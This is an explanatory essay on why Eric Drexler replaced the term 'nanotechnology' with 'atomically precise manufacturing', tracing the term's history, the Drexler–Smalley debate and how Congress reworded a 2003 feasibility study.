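# Why Eric Drexler replaced "nanotechnology" with "atomically precise manufacturing"

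## What Drexler proposed and the names he gave it

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology in which arrays of nanoscale machines would guide reactive molecules into place to build large, useful products with every atom in its designed position. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, published an early version of the idea in 1981 and made it famous under the name "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Over the next two decades, people also began using the word for much other research on small structures, from coatings to computer chips. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler replaced it with "atomically precise manufacturing".

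A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the length of a handful of atoms in a row. In its broad sense, "nanotechnology" now covers research and technology at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), announced in 2000, coordinates US federal agencies' spending on nanoscale research and uses the word in this broad sense.

### How the factory would work

In ordinary chemistry, heat makes molecules collide at random, and chemists control which collisions form bonds by choosing the ingredients, temperature and catalyst. Drexler proposed a machine that would hold a reactive molecule, move it to a chosen site on the workpiece and position it at the right angle, so that it bonds there and not at an identical site nearby. He calls this mechanosynthesis, which the publisher's summary of his main technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), defines as "the use of mechanical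 devices to guide molecular reactions".

Drexler described the whole process in an interview with the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published as *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015). Simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon go into the factory. Nanoscale devices with motors and gearboxes bind these molecules and bring them together in the order that a data file specifies. The reactions yield small, atomically precise blocks, larger devices join the blocks into components, and a finished product comes out. The machine would be the size of a desktop appliance or bigger. *Molecular Nanotechnology*, a paper from Zyvex Labs, a company founded to pursue the idea, describes the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's layout for the joining stages. A chamber 10 centimetres wide receives parts from four chambers of 2.5 centimetres, each of these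 receives parts from four smaller ones, and so on down to the molecular scale.

The claimed speed comes from the devices' small size and large number. In the interview, Drexler assumed that a device moves molecules along at 10 centimetres per second, spaced one nanometre apart, which gives 100 million reactions per second. He cut that figure to one million to allow for the rest of the machinery, and still concluded that a factory could make the parts for another metre-scale factory in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

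A simple calculation, which is not Drexler's, shows why the arrays matter. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. One device placing a million atoms per second would take about 1.6 trillion years to place them all, while 5 × 10^15 such devices would take 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. *Nanosystems* gives the same figure as the upper limit for assembling a one-kilogram object.

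No such factory exists, and nobody has built the machine arrays that would go inside it. In a separate review, Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether APM is feasible even in principle. Laboratories can do isolated parts of the job. A scanning probe microscope has a fine tip that can push single atoms and molecules around on a surface, but it makes only one tiny structure at a time. Researchers have used this method to bond molecules one by one, as in *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation*.

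Drexler's preferred route starts with soft machines made of biological molecules and working in liquid. They would move in steps of about a nanometre and be too coarse and wobbly to place small molecules, but they could place larger building blocks. They would build stiffer, more capable machines, which would eventually lead to dry factories working in hard materials. He would keep the liquid for as long as possible, because random motion in a liquid delivers molecules without the machinery that a dry factory needs.

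### From assemblers to factories

*Engines of Creation* centred on the assembler, a molecule-sized building machine. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded in 1986, quotes his description of devices that "will be able to bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". Some assemblers would copy themselves, and swarms of them would work together to build large objects. This idea led to the grey goo scenario, in which nanomachines escape control and consume the living world to make more of themselves.

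Within a few years Drexler had changed the design. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the factory he worked out in 1991 and 1992, in which each specialised device does one job and none can copy itself. In a letter added to the anniversary edition of his first book, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Drexler called the replicating assembler needlessly complex and inefficient. He told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that grey goo has nothing to do with factory-style machinery. The proposal no longer includes a free-living microscopic machine that copies itself, but a factory could still make the parts for another factory.

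APM therefore refers more to the factory Drexler described in 1992 than to the assemblers he described in 1986. He also claims less for it. *Engines of Creation* claims that assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, but warns that they could not build everything that could exist. Drexler said in 2015 that APM does not include a "universal assembler". For this reason, Open Philanthropy treats the 1986 and 1992 versions as separate concepts, and adds that Drexler considers his analysis of the earlier one less certain.

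### The names in order

Drexler first called his proposal "molecular engineering", a term he used in the title of his 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In it, he proposed redesigning proteins, the molecular machinery of living cells, until they could position reactive molecules with atomic precision. The historian McCray points out in *The Once & Future Nano King* that the word "nanotechnology" does not appear in the paper.

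*Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the word "nanotechnology". In it, Drexler divided all technology into two kinds. "Bulk technology", from flint tools to silicon chips, handles atoms in large groups, while "molecular technology" would handle them individually and under control. He wrote that he would use "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" interchangeably, so his definition excluded silicon chips. That passage is unchanged in *Engines of Creation 2.0*.

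Drexler was not the first to use the word "nanotechnology". Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese engineer who worked on high-precision machining, introduced it in 1974. He defined it as the "separation, consolidation, and deformation of materials by one atom or one molecule", a definition reproduced in *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*. Taniguchi was concerned with how finely a workshop can shape a surface, although his definition sounds close to Drexler's idea. In *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, Drexler (2003) acknowledged the earlier use without naming Taniguchi, and cited precision glass polishing as an example. A broad meaning was also current in Britain almost from the start. According to the Foresight Institute, a British trade journal reported on funding for nanotechnology in November 1987, more than a decade before the NNI, and defined it by dimensions or tolerances of 0.1 to 100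 nanometres.

By 1990 Drexler was using the term "molecular nanotechnology". It appears in Drexler (1990), *Nanotechnology Progress*, a newsletter column from that November, and in *Unbounding the Future*, the popular book he wrote with two co-authors the following year. The adjective distinguished his sense of "nanotechnology" from the broader one, but the new term's meaning was never precise. Zyvex Labs used it for positioning molecules under software control to make atomically precise products, while Open Philanthropy used it for the mobile assemblers Drexler proposed in 1986. In 2015 Drexler himself called it "a broad and less well defined concept".

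Drexler also took up a narrower term, "molecular manufacturing", in the early 1990s. It meant the core production process, which he later defined as large-scale mechanosynthesis based on positional control of reactive molecules. The summary of *Nanosystems* calls molecular manufacturing the key to implementing molecular nanotechnologies, the wider field that it would open up.

Drexler proposed the oddest of the names, "zettatechnology", in 2003. In *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, written for a Royal Society working group in Britain, he conceded that researchers had settled on the broad meaning of "nanotechnology" and recommended following them. He then needed a new word for his own proposal, and he based it on the number of parts rather than their size. A large product of molecular manufacturing would contain roughly 10^21 designed parts, and "zetta-" is the prefix for 10^21. He noted that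 this was more than all the transistors the world had made up to then.

Drexler's paper does not give the size of such a part, but it can be roughly estimated. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so dividing it into 10^21 parts leaves about 50,000 atoms in each. At the density of diamond, those atoms would fill a cube between six and seven nanometres on a side. The name thus makes clear, as "nanotechnology" does not, that the products would be large objects with an enormous number of engineered components, whereas a tub of nanoparticles has none.

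In 2007, the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a US research organisation, published a technology roadmap that used another term, "productive nanosystems", for nanoscale systems that make atomically specified structures under program control. The term covered the early stages as well as the goal. In the roadmap, devices assembled from DNA and protein were to lead, through several generations of better devices, to desktop-scale factories.

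"Atomically precise manufacturing" (APM) was already in use before *Radical Abundance*. Freitas and Merkle quote a report by Mike Treder, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, on a conference in March 2004. Treder reported that James Von Ehr, the founder of Zyvex, had announced a ten-year plan to build a molecular assembler, which Treder described as "a machine system capable of atomically precise manufacturing at the nanoscale". The phrase may have been Treder's own, since Zyvex's website that year used "molecularly precise manufacturing". Von Ehr had used it himself by 2 November 2005, the date of the talk summarised in Von Ehr (2005), *Assembly Pathway to Nanotechnology*. Zyvex Labs' *Zyvex Corporation Timeline* describes the firm as founded in 1997 to develop APM, but the company wrote that description years later, so it is not evidence that the phrase was in use in 1997. It is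 not known who coined the phrase.

Von Ehr's version differed somewhat from Drexler's. He described a process in which the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope strips hydrogen from chosen spots on a silicon surface, and repeated cycles of deposition then build up a three-dimensional structure. McCray quotes two conditions from *Radical Abundance*: "products built with atomic precision" and "manufacturing using machinery based on nanoscale devices". Zyvex's process, as Von Ehr described it in 2005, meets only the first, because the product would be atomically precise but the tool is a laboratory instrument.

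Others had adopted the phrase well before Drexler's 2013 book, *Radical Abundance*. According to InterNano, Zyvex led an APM consortium of government, industry and academic partners from late 2007. Von Ehr and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson both used the phrase when they endorsed the roadmap in January 2008 (Foresight Institute, 2008). Drexler made it his main term in *Radical Abundance* and again in October 2013 in *Nano Solutions* (2013), a report he wrote with Dennis Pamlin.

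In the 2015 interview, he described APM as "roughly synonymous" with molecular manufacturing. By his own account, then, he had given a twenty-year-old proposal a new name without "nano" in it and added no new technical content. He later used other names. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an article in his newsletter AI Prospects, he writes of "atomically-precise mass fabrication" and "generative nanotechnology", the second of which brings back the word "nanotechnology".

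### Four objects under two names

The practical difference between the names shows up when one tries to sort actual things by them.

| Object | Nanotechnology, broad sense | APM |
|---|---|---|
| Nanoparticle in sunscreen | Yes: it measures under 100 nanometres | No: a bulk process makes the particles, and nobody chooses where an atom goes |
| Computer chip | Yes: it has nanoscale features | No: chip plants make very complex patterns but lack atomic precision |
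| Folded-DNA structure | Yes: it is a designed nanoscale object | No: the strands fold by themselves in solution, and the method cannot make large objects to order |
| Drexler's proposed factory | Yes: its working parts are nanoscale machines | Yes |

Everything in the table counts as nanotechnology, but only the factory, which does not exist, counts as APM. A toxicity study of sunscreen particles is therefore nanotechnology research with no bearing on Drexler's factory, and a nanotechnology budget may include no money for the factory. Drexler saw one advantage in the confusion, writing in 2003 that if the chips in everyone's computer are nanotechnology, then broad fears of nanotechnology become absurd.

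The folded DNA is hard to classify. Its designers choose the sequence of every strand, and Drexler wrote in 2006 that such structures already reached a million atoms and took one working day to design and make. They are smaller than what APM would build and no machine guides their bonds, but they come much closer to APM in precision. Drexler places them on the path to the factory, as frameworks to which engineers could attach proteins and other working parts of the first molecular machines.

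## Drexler's account of how the word changed and why he replaced it

Drexler attributes the confusion over "nanotechnology" to the success of his own idea. He says his 1986 vision made the word exciting, and researchers doing other work adopted it because it attracted interest and money. The leaders of the enlarged field, he says, then disowned the vision because its dangers might alarm the public. He had given this account by 2003 and repeated it in 2024, although his tone towards the scientists has varied a good deal.

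### Money and fear

His sharpest version is *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004), an article in the *Bulletin of Science, Technology & Society*. There he calls his proposal "the Feynman vision", after the physicist Richard Feynman, who described manipulating matter at the level of atoms and molecules in a 1959 talk. The vision, Drexler argues, made nanotechnology a buzzword and started a worldwide race to develop it. (People who write the field's history keep asking how much influence the talk really had, as the magazine of Caltech, Feynman's university, has noted.)

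The definition of "nanotechnology" then widened to include any technology with nanoscale features, so a chemist who made fine particles could use the name without changing the work. In his 2003 paper for the Royal Society's working group, Drexler lists microlithography (the printing of tiny patterns onto chips), fine particles, thin fibres and chemistry among the work that took the new label. People now associated the word both with the enormous promise and danger of the vision and with research already under way on particles and fibres.

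Researchers who benefited from the glamour of the word "nanotechnology" also faced public fears about machines they were not building. Drexler thought it natural for them to want to dissociate their work from "promises and dangers that they neither understand nor plan to deliver". This part of his explanation doesn't assume a conspiracy, since a fibre chemist who is asked by a journalist about self-copying machines has good reason to say that nanotechnology has nothing to do with them.

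In the 2004 article, Drexler described a "funding coalition" that misunderstood the vision, distrusted its promise and feared that public concern about its dangers might interfere with research money. He wrote that the coalition's leaders had tried to narrow the word again to exclude only that vision. Part of his complaint is that this exclusion is inconsistent. If nanoscale features make a computer chip nanotechnology, they do the same for a factory full of nanoscale machines, so excluding only the factory requires a further reason. The reason critics gave, most famously the chemist Richard Smalley, was that the machines could not work, but Drexler considered their arguments misdirected.

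"Nanotechnology" had other meanings from early on, as Taniguchi's usage of 1974 and the British definition of 1987 show. Drexler therefore oversimplified when he said in a Forbes interview, *Nanotechnology's Revolutionary Next Phase* (2013), that the word essentially meant APM at the outset. These dates better fit the narrower claim that the broad meaning already existed, but few people had a reason to use the word until his proposal made it exciting.

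### The nanobots

In the preface to *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler gives popular culture a large share of the blame. During the 1990s, he writes, public and scientific visions "drifted and followed divergent paths". Popular ideas lost touch with science, while scientists turned to work that would attract research funding and produce results soon. People who had expected a revolution saw none coming, and nanotechnology began to look like "a hyped disappointment".

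Reviewers of the book retell this history in more detail. The book blogger Mal Warwick describes journalists who wrote enthusiastically about tiny robots that would break up blood clots, and science fiction writers who moved on to stories of grey goo. In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine about self-replicating nanobots. In Warwick's summary, the managers of the new federal programme came to share Joy's fear and redefined the field by size, without mentioning atoms or molecules. The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space* gives a later date. In its account, the last references to APM were gone from the programme's strategic plan by 2004. Both reviewers are summarising Drexler, so they add no independent evidence of what the officials did or why.

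Drexler says little in his account about his own part in spreading the nanobot. *Book Review* (2018), a blog post by a reader who had hoped for a mea culpa, points out that the public got its picture of nanobots from *Engines of Creation* (1986), a much easier book than *Nanosystems*. According to this reader, Drexler never acknowledges in *Radical Abundance* that the ideas he now finds so annoying were once his own. The historian McCray is kinder, and treats the nanobot as an example of other people taking over what Drexler had imagined. The reader's complaint still seems fair, because the self-copying assemblers were in the 1986 book. Drexler partly corrected this in his 2006 letter, which rejected them, but the letter reached people who were buying a twenty-year-old book, and by then nanobots had long been appearing in films and novels.

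He has also complained about a related picture of machines with tiny fingers that pick up single atoms and stack them. In AI Prospects he blames it for a "pointless, toxic controversy" and replies that the machines would guide reactive molecules instead. Yet in 2004 he himself described the vision as nanomachines that build with "atom-by-atom control". That description is defensible, since every atom would end up in a planned place, but it could easily lead a reader to imagine the fingers. The phrase "atomically precise" is safer because it describes the finished product and leaves open how the machinery handles the atoms. Drexler does not give this as a reason for the new name.

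### Relevant work under other names

Drexler argues that "nanotechnology" covers too little as well as too much. He writes in the preface to *Radical Abundance* that people seldom apply the word to much of the most important research, and that this "simple problem of labeling" has obscured how far the work has come. In the Forbes interview, he compared getting APM out of typical materials science to getting a Swiss watch out of a cement mixer. He said the progress had been in the molecular sciences, and that anyone watching materials science for signs of APM would be taken by surprise.

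This is the best practical argument for a new name. An official who tracked the subject in 2013 by searching for "nanotechnology" would have found many papers on coatings and missed much of the work in protein engineering, the route Drexler had proposed in 1981. Filtering out the irrelevant papers would not have recovered the missing ones.

The argument holds better for proteins than for DNA. Researchers who fold DNA into designed shapes call their field "DNA nanotechnology", and the phrase appears in Open Philanthropy's notes of its conversation with Drexler. Protein design later gave him a supporting example. In the original version of his newsletter article, emailed to subscribers on 31 March 2024, he credited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and newer AI design tools with removing an obstacle that had held up the 1981 plan for forty years.

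Drexler also gives his bluntest summary of the history in that email, *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* (2024), writing that nanotechnology "became boring" when the term "got hijacked to fund research into nanomaterials". The web page softens "boring" to "far less interesting" but keeps the claim that the term was hijacked.

### What the new name was meant to do

Drexler gave his plainest reason for the change in September 2013, when he lectured in the Netherlands. He told the interviewer for the University of Groningen's *The solution to all our problems* (2013) that "nanotechnology" was "too broad and flexible" and that people now used it for all sorts of things, "which takes the focus away from what it is really about". The same article also claims that lobby groups hijacked the US programme to market "nano" creams and window cleaners, but those are the interviewer's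 words, not Drexler's. His stated aim was only to have a name that referred to one thing.

Drexler also applied the name to earlier work. *Big nanotech: towards post-industrial manufacturing* (2013), the first of a series of columns he wrote for the Guardian's website, lists three documents in support of APM: a study by the US National Academy of Sciences, his own doctoral dissertation and the technology roadmap. The dissertation is more than a decade older than the earliest known uses of the phrase, and the relevant part of the Academy's 2006 study is titled "Technical Feasibility of Site-Specific Chemistry for Large-Scale Manufacturing". A newcomer could easily read both without realising that they concern the same proposal, and a single name connects them. The name also obscures a change in the proposal. In the preface, Drexler describes what he introduced in 1986 as manufacturing with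 nanoscale machinery, which makes the assemblers of *Engines of Creation* sound much more like the factory he designed five years later than they were.

Drexler's second purpose was to distance the technology from particles and nanobots, though the evidence for this is less direct. In a later column, *Big nanotech: an unexpected future* (2013), he promised "no dispersed particles, wandering bots, toxic materials, or anything gooey", only a machine that resembles a printer. He had already dismissed "nanomagicbots" and the replicators of *Star Trek* in the first column. These passages describe the technology and do not explain his choice of words, but *Book Review* presents the new name as his response to both misunderstandings of the old one.

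"Manufacturing" shifts attention from the size of things to how people make them. Drexler explained the process by comparing it with digital electronics, which uses arrays of fast nanoscale devices to arrange bits into an image on a tablet computer. APM would use arrays of fast nanoscale devices to arrange atoms and molecules into the tablet itself. He called the result "a factory in a box". McCray sees the new term as being about building things rather than studying what nanoparticles do to fish. He adds that "manufacturing" suggests industry and therefore jobs, which he considers good strategy. The connection to jobs is McCray's inference, and it fits badly with what Drexler wrote. A passage from *Radical Abundance* quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes* states that the production process itself would incur no labour cost. In the Guardian, Drexler listed collapsing demand for labour,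 natural resources and conventional products first among the problems APM could cause.

### A claim that engineers can check

Drexler's larger hope was that engineers would judge the proposal by calculation. He calls the method exploratory engineering, which studies systems that today's tools cannot build, using only questions that today's science can answer. In the book he contrasts its logic with that of physics. A universal theory must hold for every physical system, so one counterexample disproves it, whereas one sound example is enough to prove that some working system could exist. Engineers can also tolerate ignorance that would trouble a scientist. If predictions might be wrong by 10 per cent for unknown reasons, the engineer adds a 50 per cent safety margin.

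Drexler's favourite precedent is spaceflight. The computer programmer John Walker, who reviewed the book on his website Fourmilab, recounts that by 1903 the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had shown that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, though he had no idea how to build the engines. When the Groningen interviewer pressed Drexler for an example of the precision manufacturing he had in mind, Drexler had none. He answered that people in the 1950s should have asked how big a rocket a trip to the moon would need, rather than asking for the largest sample of moon rock.

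A vague name gets in the way of this method. An engineer can calculate the forces, errors and waste heat in a factory that guides reactive molecules into place at a stated rate, but not whether "technology between 1 and 100 nanometres" will work, because that is a range of sizes. In the Guardian, Drexler put the question "What is it?" before whether anyone could build it, what it could make and what the consequences would be. He warned that without an answer to the first question, any conversation "will immediately run off the rails". The Space Review concludes from the book that confusion over the definition kept engineering methods out of the US programme, so no roadmap could emerge, and funders gave large sums for work on small things instead of for progress towards APM.

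Drexler himself asked for much less. In the 1990s he had told Walker that "you can buy a lot of chemistry for a billion dollars", but in Groningen he spoke of perhaps a few million, for better molecular design software. He wanted to review existing molecular tools, bring together specialists who did not know one another's fields, and define the remaining problems. A clear name would help such a group form, but it would not show whether the factory could work. A design on paper can show that only if its calculations include everything that could go wrong.

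### Reputation

Some reviewers saw a further motive, which Drexler does not state. In a review for the Foundation for Economic Education, Phil Bowermaster wrote that Drexler avoided "nanotechnology" because the word was tainted by hype and bureaucratic mismanagement. McCray saw the renaming as part of a wider "rehabilitation" that also included Drexler's position at Oxford, his public talks and his articles in the mainstream press. The book's tone supports this reading. Walker, an admirer, found it so reserved that it often read like a think-tank white paper, and noted a passage in which Drexler urges readers to "curb their enthusiasm".

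Reputation cannot be the whole explanation. Drexler was already using "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish his own meaning in the early 1990s, when his reputation needed little repair and journalists and the public still largely took their idea of the field from him. Reputation better explains "zettatechnology", which he proposed in 2003, the year President Bush signed a nanotechnology research act that bore little resemblance to what Drexler had promoted. By then he had reason both to distinguish his meaning and to repair his reputation, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which led him to propose the name.

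### How far he gave up the old word

Walker writes that Drexler "concedes the word" to the recipients of federal grants, but Drexler had already conceded it ten years earlier, when he advised the Royal Society's working group to follow general usage. He was still using the word in 2013. The full title of his new book is *Radical Abundance: How a Revolution in Nanotechnology Will Change Civilization*, and the publisher, Hachette Book Group, introduces him as "the founding father of nanotechnology". The publisher may have had its own reasons to keep a famous word on the cover, but Drexler himself calls large-scale APM "the heart of advanced nanotechnology" in the preface.

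The Guardian columns, which appeared under the heading "Big nanotech", follow the same pattern. Drexler began the series by asking what would happen if nanotechnology could deliver on its "original promise". He then described digital electronics as today's leading nanotechnology and APM as tomorrow's. Here he used the word broadly, with APM as one kind of nanotechnology among others. In *Engines of Creation*, by contrast, nanotechnology was supposed to replace silicon chips.

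By 2024 Drexler was again adding adjectives to "nanotechnology", as he had in 1990. The article he emailed that March had "advanced nanotechnology" in its title and "transformative nanotechnologies" in its text. On the web page, both phrases are now "generative nanotechnologies".

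## Why scientists, officials and historians see it differently

In Drexler's account, the leaders of the enlarged field disowned his vision because they feared for their research money. Many scientists, however, said they kept their distance because they did not believe the machines could work. They had expressed that doubt for years before President Clinton announced the NNI in January 2000.

### The rift before the programme

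*Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) traces how the NNI's advocates won its funding. It describes how scientists in the 1990s worked hard to separate their own research from the forecasts of Drexler and his followers, which one critic called "nanoreligion". Others complained that the enthusiasts were squandering the credit that laboratory researchers had earned. The researchers thought Drexler was taking advantage of their results, and he had the same complaint about their use of his vision.

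MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a Foresight Institute conference in California in November 1998 that both groups attended. It drew about 300 people, more than 120 of them from universities and government laboratories. At the first conference, in 1989, over half the talks had dealt with policy, computation theory, social consequences and Drexler's assemblers. By 1998 the speakers were discussing carbon nanotubes, molecular wires and the motors inside living cells. In his lunchtime speech, Drexler attacked his critics and declared that "there is no controversy", saying nobody had given him a valid technical criticism. The audience listened politely and did not argue.

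The Harvard chemist George Whitesides, a pioneer of molecular self-assembly, told the magazine that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as real expertise grew. Ralph Merkle, by then a director of the Foresight Institute, said computer scientists were comfortable with assemblers because "You can do it on a computer". He accepted that chemists and physicists would take longer to convince.

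### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, the best-known critic, began as an admirer. He was a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. An article in Caltech's magazine repeats a report that he used to call himself "a fan of Eric". By the 1998 conference, he was calling Drexler "almost a bystander" in the field.

In September 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could never work. He reasoned that a machine would have to hold every atom involved in a reaction to control it fully. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit into a space about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also expected atoms to stick to the fingers instead of coming off in the right place, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

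Drexler and several co-authors replied that the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in living cells, joins its building blocks in a set order without either problem. In an open letter in 2003, Drexler wrote that nobody had proposed using such fingers. Since 1981, he said, he had proposed building things by positioning reactive molecules, "not by manipulating individual atoms". The atoms in a molecule are already bonded together, so the machine doesn't have to hold each one.

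That letter opens the exchange in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, which *Chemical & Engineering News* ran as a cover story on 1 December 2003. Smalley welcomed the agreement about single atoms, then raised a stronger objection. He wrote that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Many atoms move together in a reaction, and a robot arm controls only a small part of that movement. For example, twenty atoms have sixty coordinates, but an arm holding a rigid object can set only six, three for position and three for angle.

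Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, steer reacting molecules by surrounding them with a large, intricately shaped group of atoms. Smalley concluded that the arm would need something very like an enzyme at its tip. He wrote that known enzymes work in water and that biology, for all its variety, cannot make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. He asked Drexler to describe an equally selective chemistry that worked without water, if he had one.

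Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and that positioning would provide much of the control. Conveyors and positioning devices would prevent most of the unwanted encounters that happen in a solution, and chemical groups fixed beside the reactive site could imitate the effects of a solvent or catalyst. Atoms the arm did not control would stay bonded to their neighbours. If a pair of molecules still gave the wrong product, the designer would change the pair, the conditions or the intended product.

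In one such step, printed in the magazine, a device moves a small carbon-bearing molecule into a strained double bond on the workpiece. It then twists by 90 degrees to break one bond and pulls to break another, leaving carbon behind. On paper, at least, this solves the problem of sticky fingers, because the twist and pull release the carbon from the tool.

In his last letter, Smalley accepted that some reactions might work this way but predicted "a very, very short list". The technical dispute is about how long that list is. Smalley offered no calculation to show that it was short. Drexler cited *Nanosystems* and computer modelling by Merkle and others, but he did not list the many dependable reactions that a factory making varied products would need.

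Smalley and Drexler were also discussing different machines. Smalley kept returning to the self-replicating nanobot of *Engines of Creation*, while Drexler answered with the factory of *Nanosystems*. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, an American journal, took Drexler's side but said the two seemed to be talking past each other.

Drexler's protest about single atoms is largely fair, since his 1981 paper does propose positioning molecules. But the image had some basis in what his own circle said. In 1999 MIT Technology Review summarised Merkle as expecting self-replicating assemblers "with robotic arms moving atoms around". Drexler later said that APM includes no universal assembler, but he had published broader claims in 1986, and a chemist who attacked them in 2001 was responding to what he had written.

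### The argument about fear

Smalley ended the exchange with an accusation unrelated to chemistry, telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 pupils near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most expressed deep worry about them.

The Foresight Institute says Bill Joy's April 2000 essay led to Smalley's attacks by making Smalley fear for government funding. Drexler's open letter quotes a remark by Smalley that is consistent with this account: "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology." But Smalley could also have believed that the chemistry was wrong, so the remark does not show that he invented his objection to protect the funding. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's warning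 affected Congress's debates on the NNI in the summer of 2000.

Drexler thought Smalley's reassurance was dangerous. He wrote that if scientists calmed the public by calling the machines impossible and turned out to be wrong, they would risk "a destructive backlash". He had argued from the beginning that the possibility of abuse was a reason for the United States and its allies to pursue the research vigorously. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that nobody needs to build anything resembling a runaway replicator, according to a summary in The New Atlantis' *Notes & Briefs*.

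### How Congress changed the study

Politicians worried about public opinion too. In the House debate of 7 May 2003, Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, said some concerns about nanotechnology belonged more to science fiction (Congressional Record, 2003). But he took the possible health effects of very small particles seriously, and warned that bad publicity had already harmed nuclear power, genetically modified food and stem cell therapies.

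The House still wanted to know whether Drexler's proposal was feasible. The House Committee on Science's report on the bill (2003) records that the president of the Foresight Institute testified in April. On 1 May the committee adopted an amendment from Representative David Wu that called for a feasibility study. The study appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* under the heading "Study on Molecular Manufacturing". On 3 December, two days after the Drexler–Smalley exchange appeared, President Bush signed a different text, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), in which the heading is "Study on Molecular Self-Assembly".

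| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale | Molecular self-assembly for that manufacture |
| Further questions | Current technology, main barriers and relevant research; if feasible, a timeframe and a research agenda | None |
| Separate safety study | Self-replicating machines, their release, and the distribution of molecular manufacturing | Self-replicating machines and their release |
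| Deadline | Three years for feasibility, six for safety | 10 June 2005 for both |

The drafters kept the House's wording in the sentence that defines the study but changed the question by inserting "molecular self-assembly for." In self-assembly, molecules join into ordered structures through their own random motion, with no machine to place them, and chemists had already achieved this many times. The drafters also left the safety study largely unchanged. Congress therefore asked for advice on standards for self-replicating machines but no longer asked whether molecular manufacturing was possible.

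Some readers took this for a mistake. Howard Lovy's blog Nanobot (2003) quoted two consultants, Tim Harper and Paul Holister, who assumed the bill's drafters had meant molecular assemblers. Lovy corrected them, and according to the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce*, they later wrote that he had assured them much thought had gone into the wording.

Nathan Tinker, executive vice president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for nanotechnology companies, gave part of the explanation to a Semiconductor Digest columnist. The resulting column, *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?*, reports that the group's leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the feasibility study was a troublesome section of the House bill. The Congressional Record lists McCain as one of five senators behind an amendment to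 the Senate's version. His involvement makes the column's account plausible, but it does not show who wrote the new phrase.

Negotiators did not have to give up the House's question to make room for the Senate's plans, so merging the two bills does not provide the more innocent explanation it might seem to. According to the American Institute of Physics's comparison of the bills, the House wanted the two studies and the Senate wanted two new research centres. The final Act contains both studies and both centres.

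Mark Modzelewski, the Alliance's president, mocked the idea that "some devious cabal" had removed the study. Yet in an interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he admitted that "we already know what the bill asks for is possible". He doubted that the study would look at molecular manufacturing, "knowing the parties influencing" it. Drexler's claim of deliberate exclusion therefore has good support in this case. But the known lobbyists represented companies, and Tinker's story does not implicate Smalley or the officials who ran the NNI.

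Officials did intervene later, when the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, held a public workshop in February 2005 for the review that the Act required. Nanobot (2005) reported that Clayton Teague, head of the NNI's coordination office, and Celia Merzbacher of the White House science office urged the reviewers to keep their focus narrow. The reviewers interpreted their task broadly instead, and their 2006 report examined Drexler's proposal despite the new wording. However, Congress no longer instructed them to draw up a research agenda if they found the technology feasible.

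The New Atlantis argued that the critics had given up their best chance to end the fear of Drexler's machines. If the machines were a fantasy, a government study could have shown that.

### Whose programme was it?

Richard Jones, a British physicist who wrote *Soft Machines*, a book on nanotechnology and biology, rejects the story of a stolen programme. He explained why in a comment on the website of The New Atlantis, after its editor, Adam Keiper, wrote about the two meanings of "nanotechnology" around the fiftieth anniversary of Feynman's 1959 talk. Jones saw a familiar fable behind the article, in which Feynman had the vision, Drexler popularised it, the US government funded it, and chemists and materials scientists then hijacked the money. He called this "hugely misleading at almost every point".

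Jones starts with Feynman's talk, which he argues offered a loose set of ideas about control on a small scale rather than a plan for one technology. Some of those ideas succeeded without Drexler. Writing at very small sizes became the basis of modern computing, and stacking materials in layers of precise atomic thickness led to white light-emitting diodes and the lasers in DVD players. Only two of the ideas contributed to Drexler's vision: huge numbers of tiny factories working in parallel, and chemical synthesis by physical means. Researchers have since pursued the second with scanning tunnelling microscopes, and Jones judges it harder and less useful so far than people expected.

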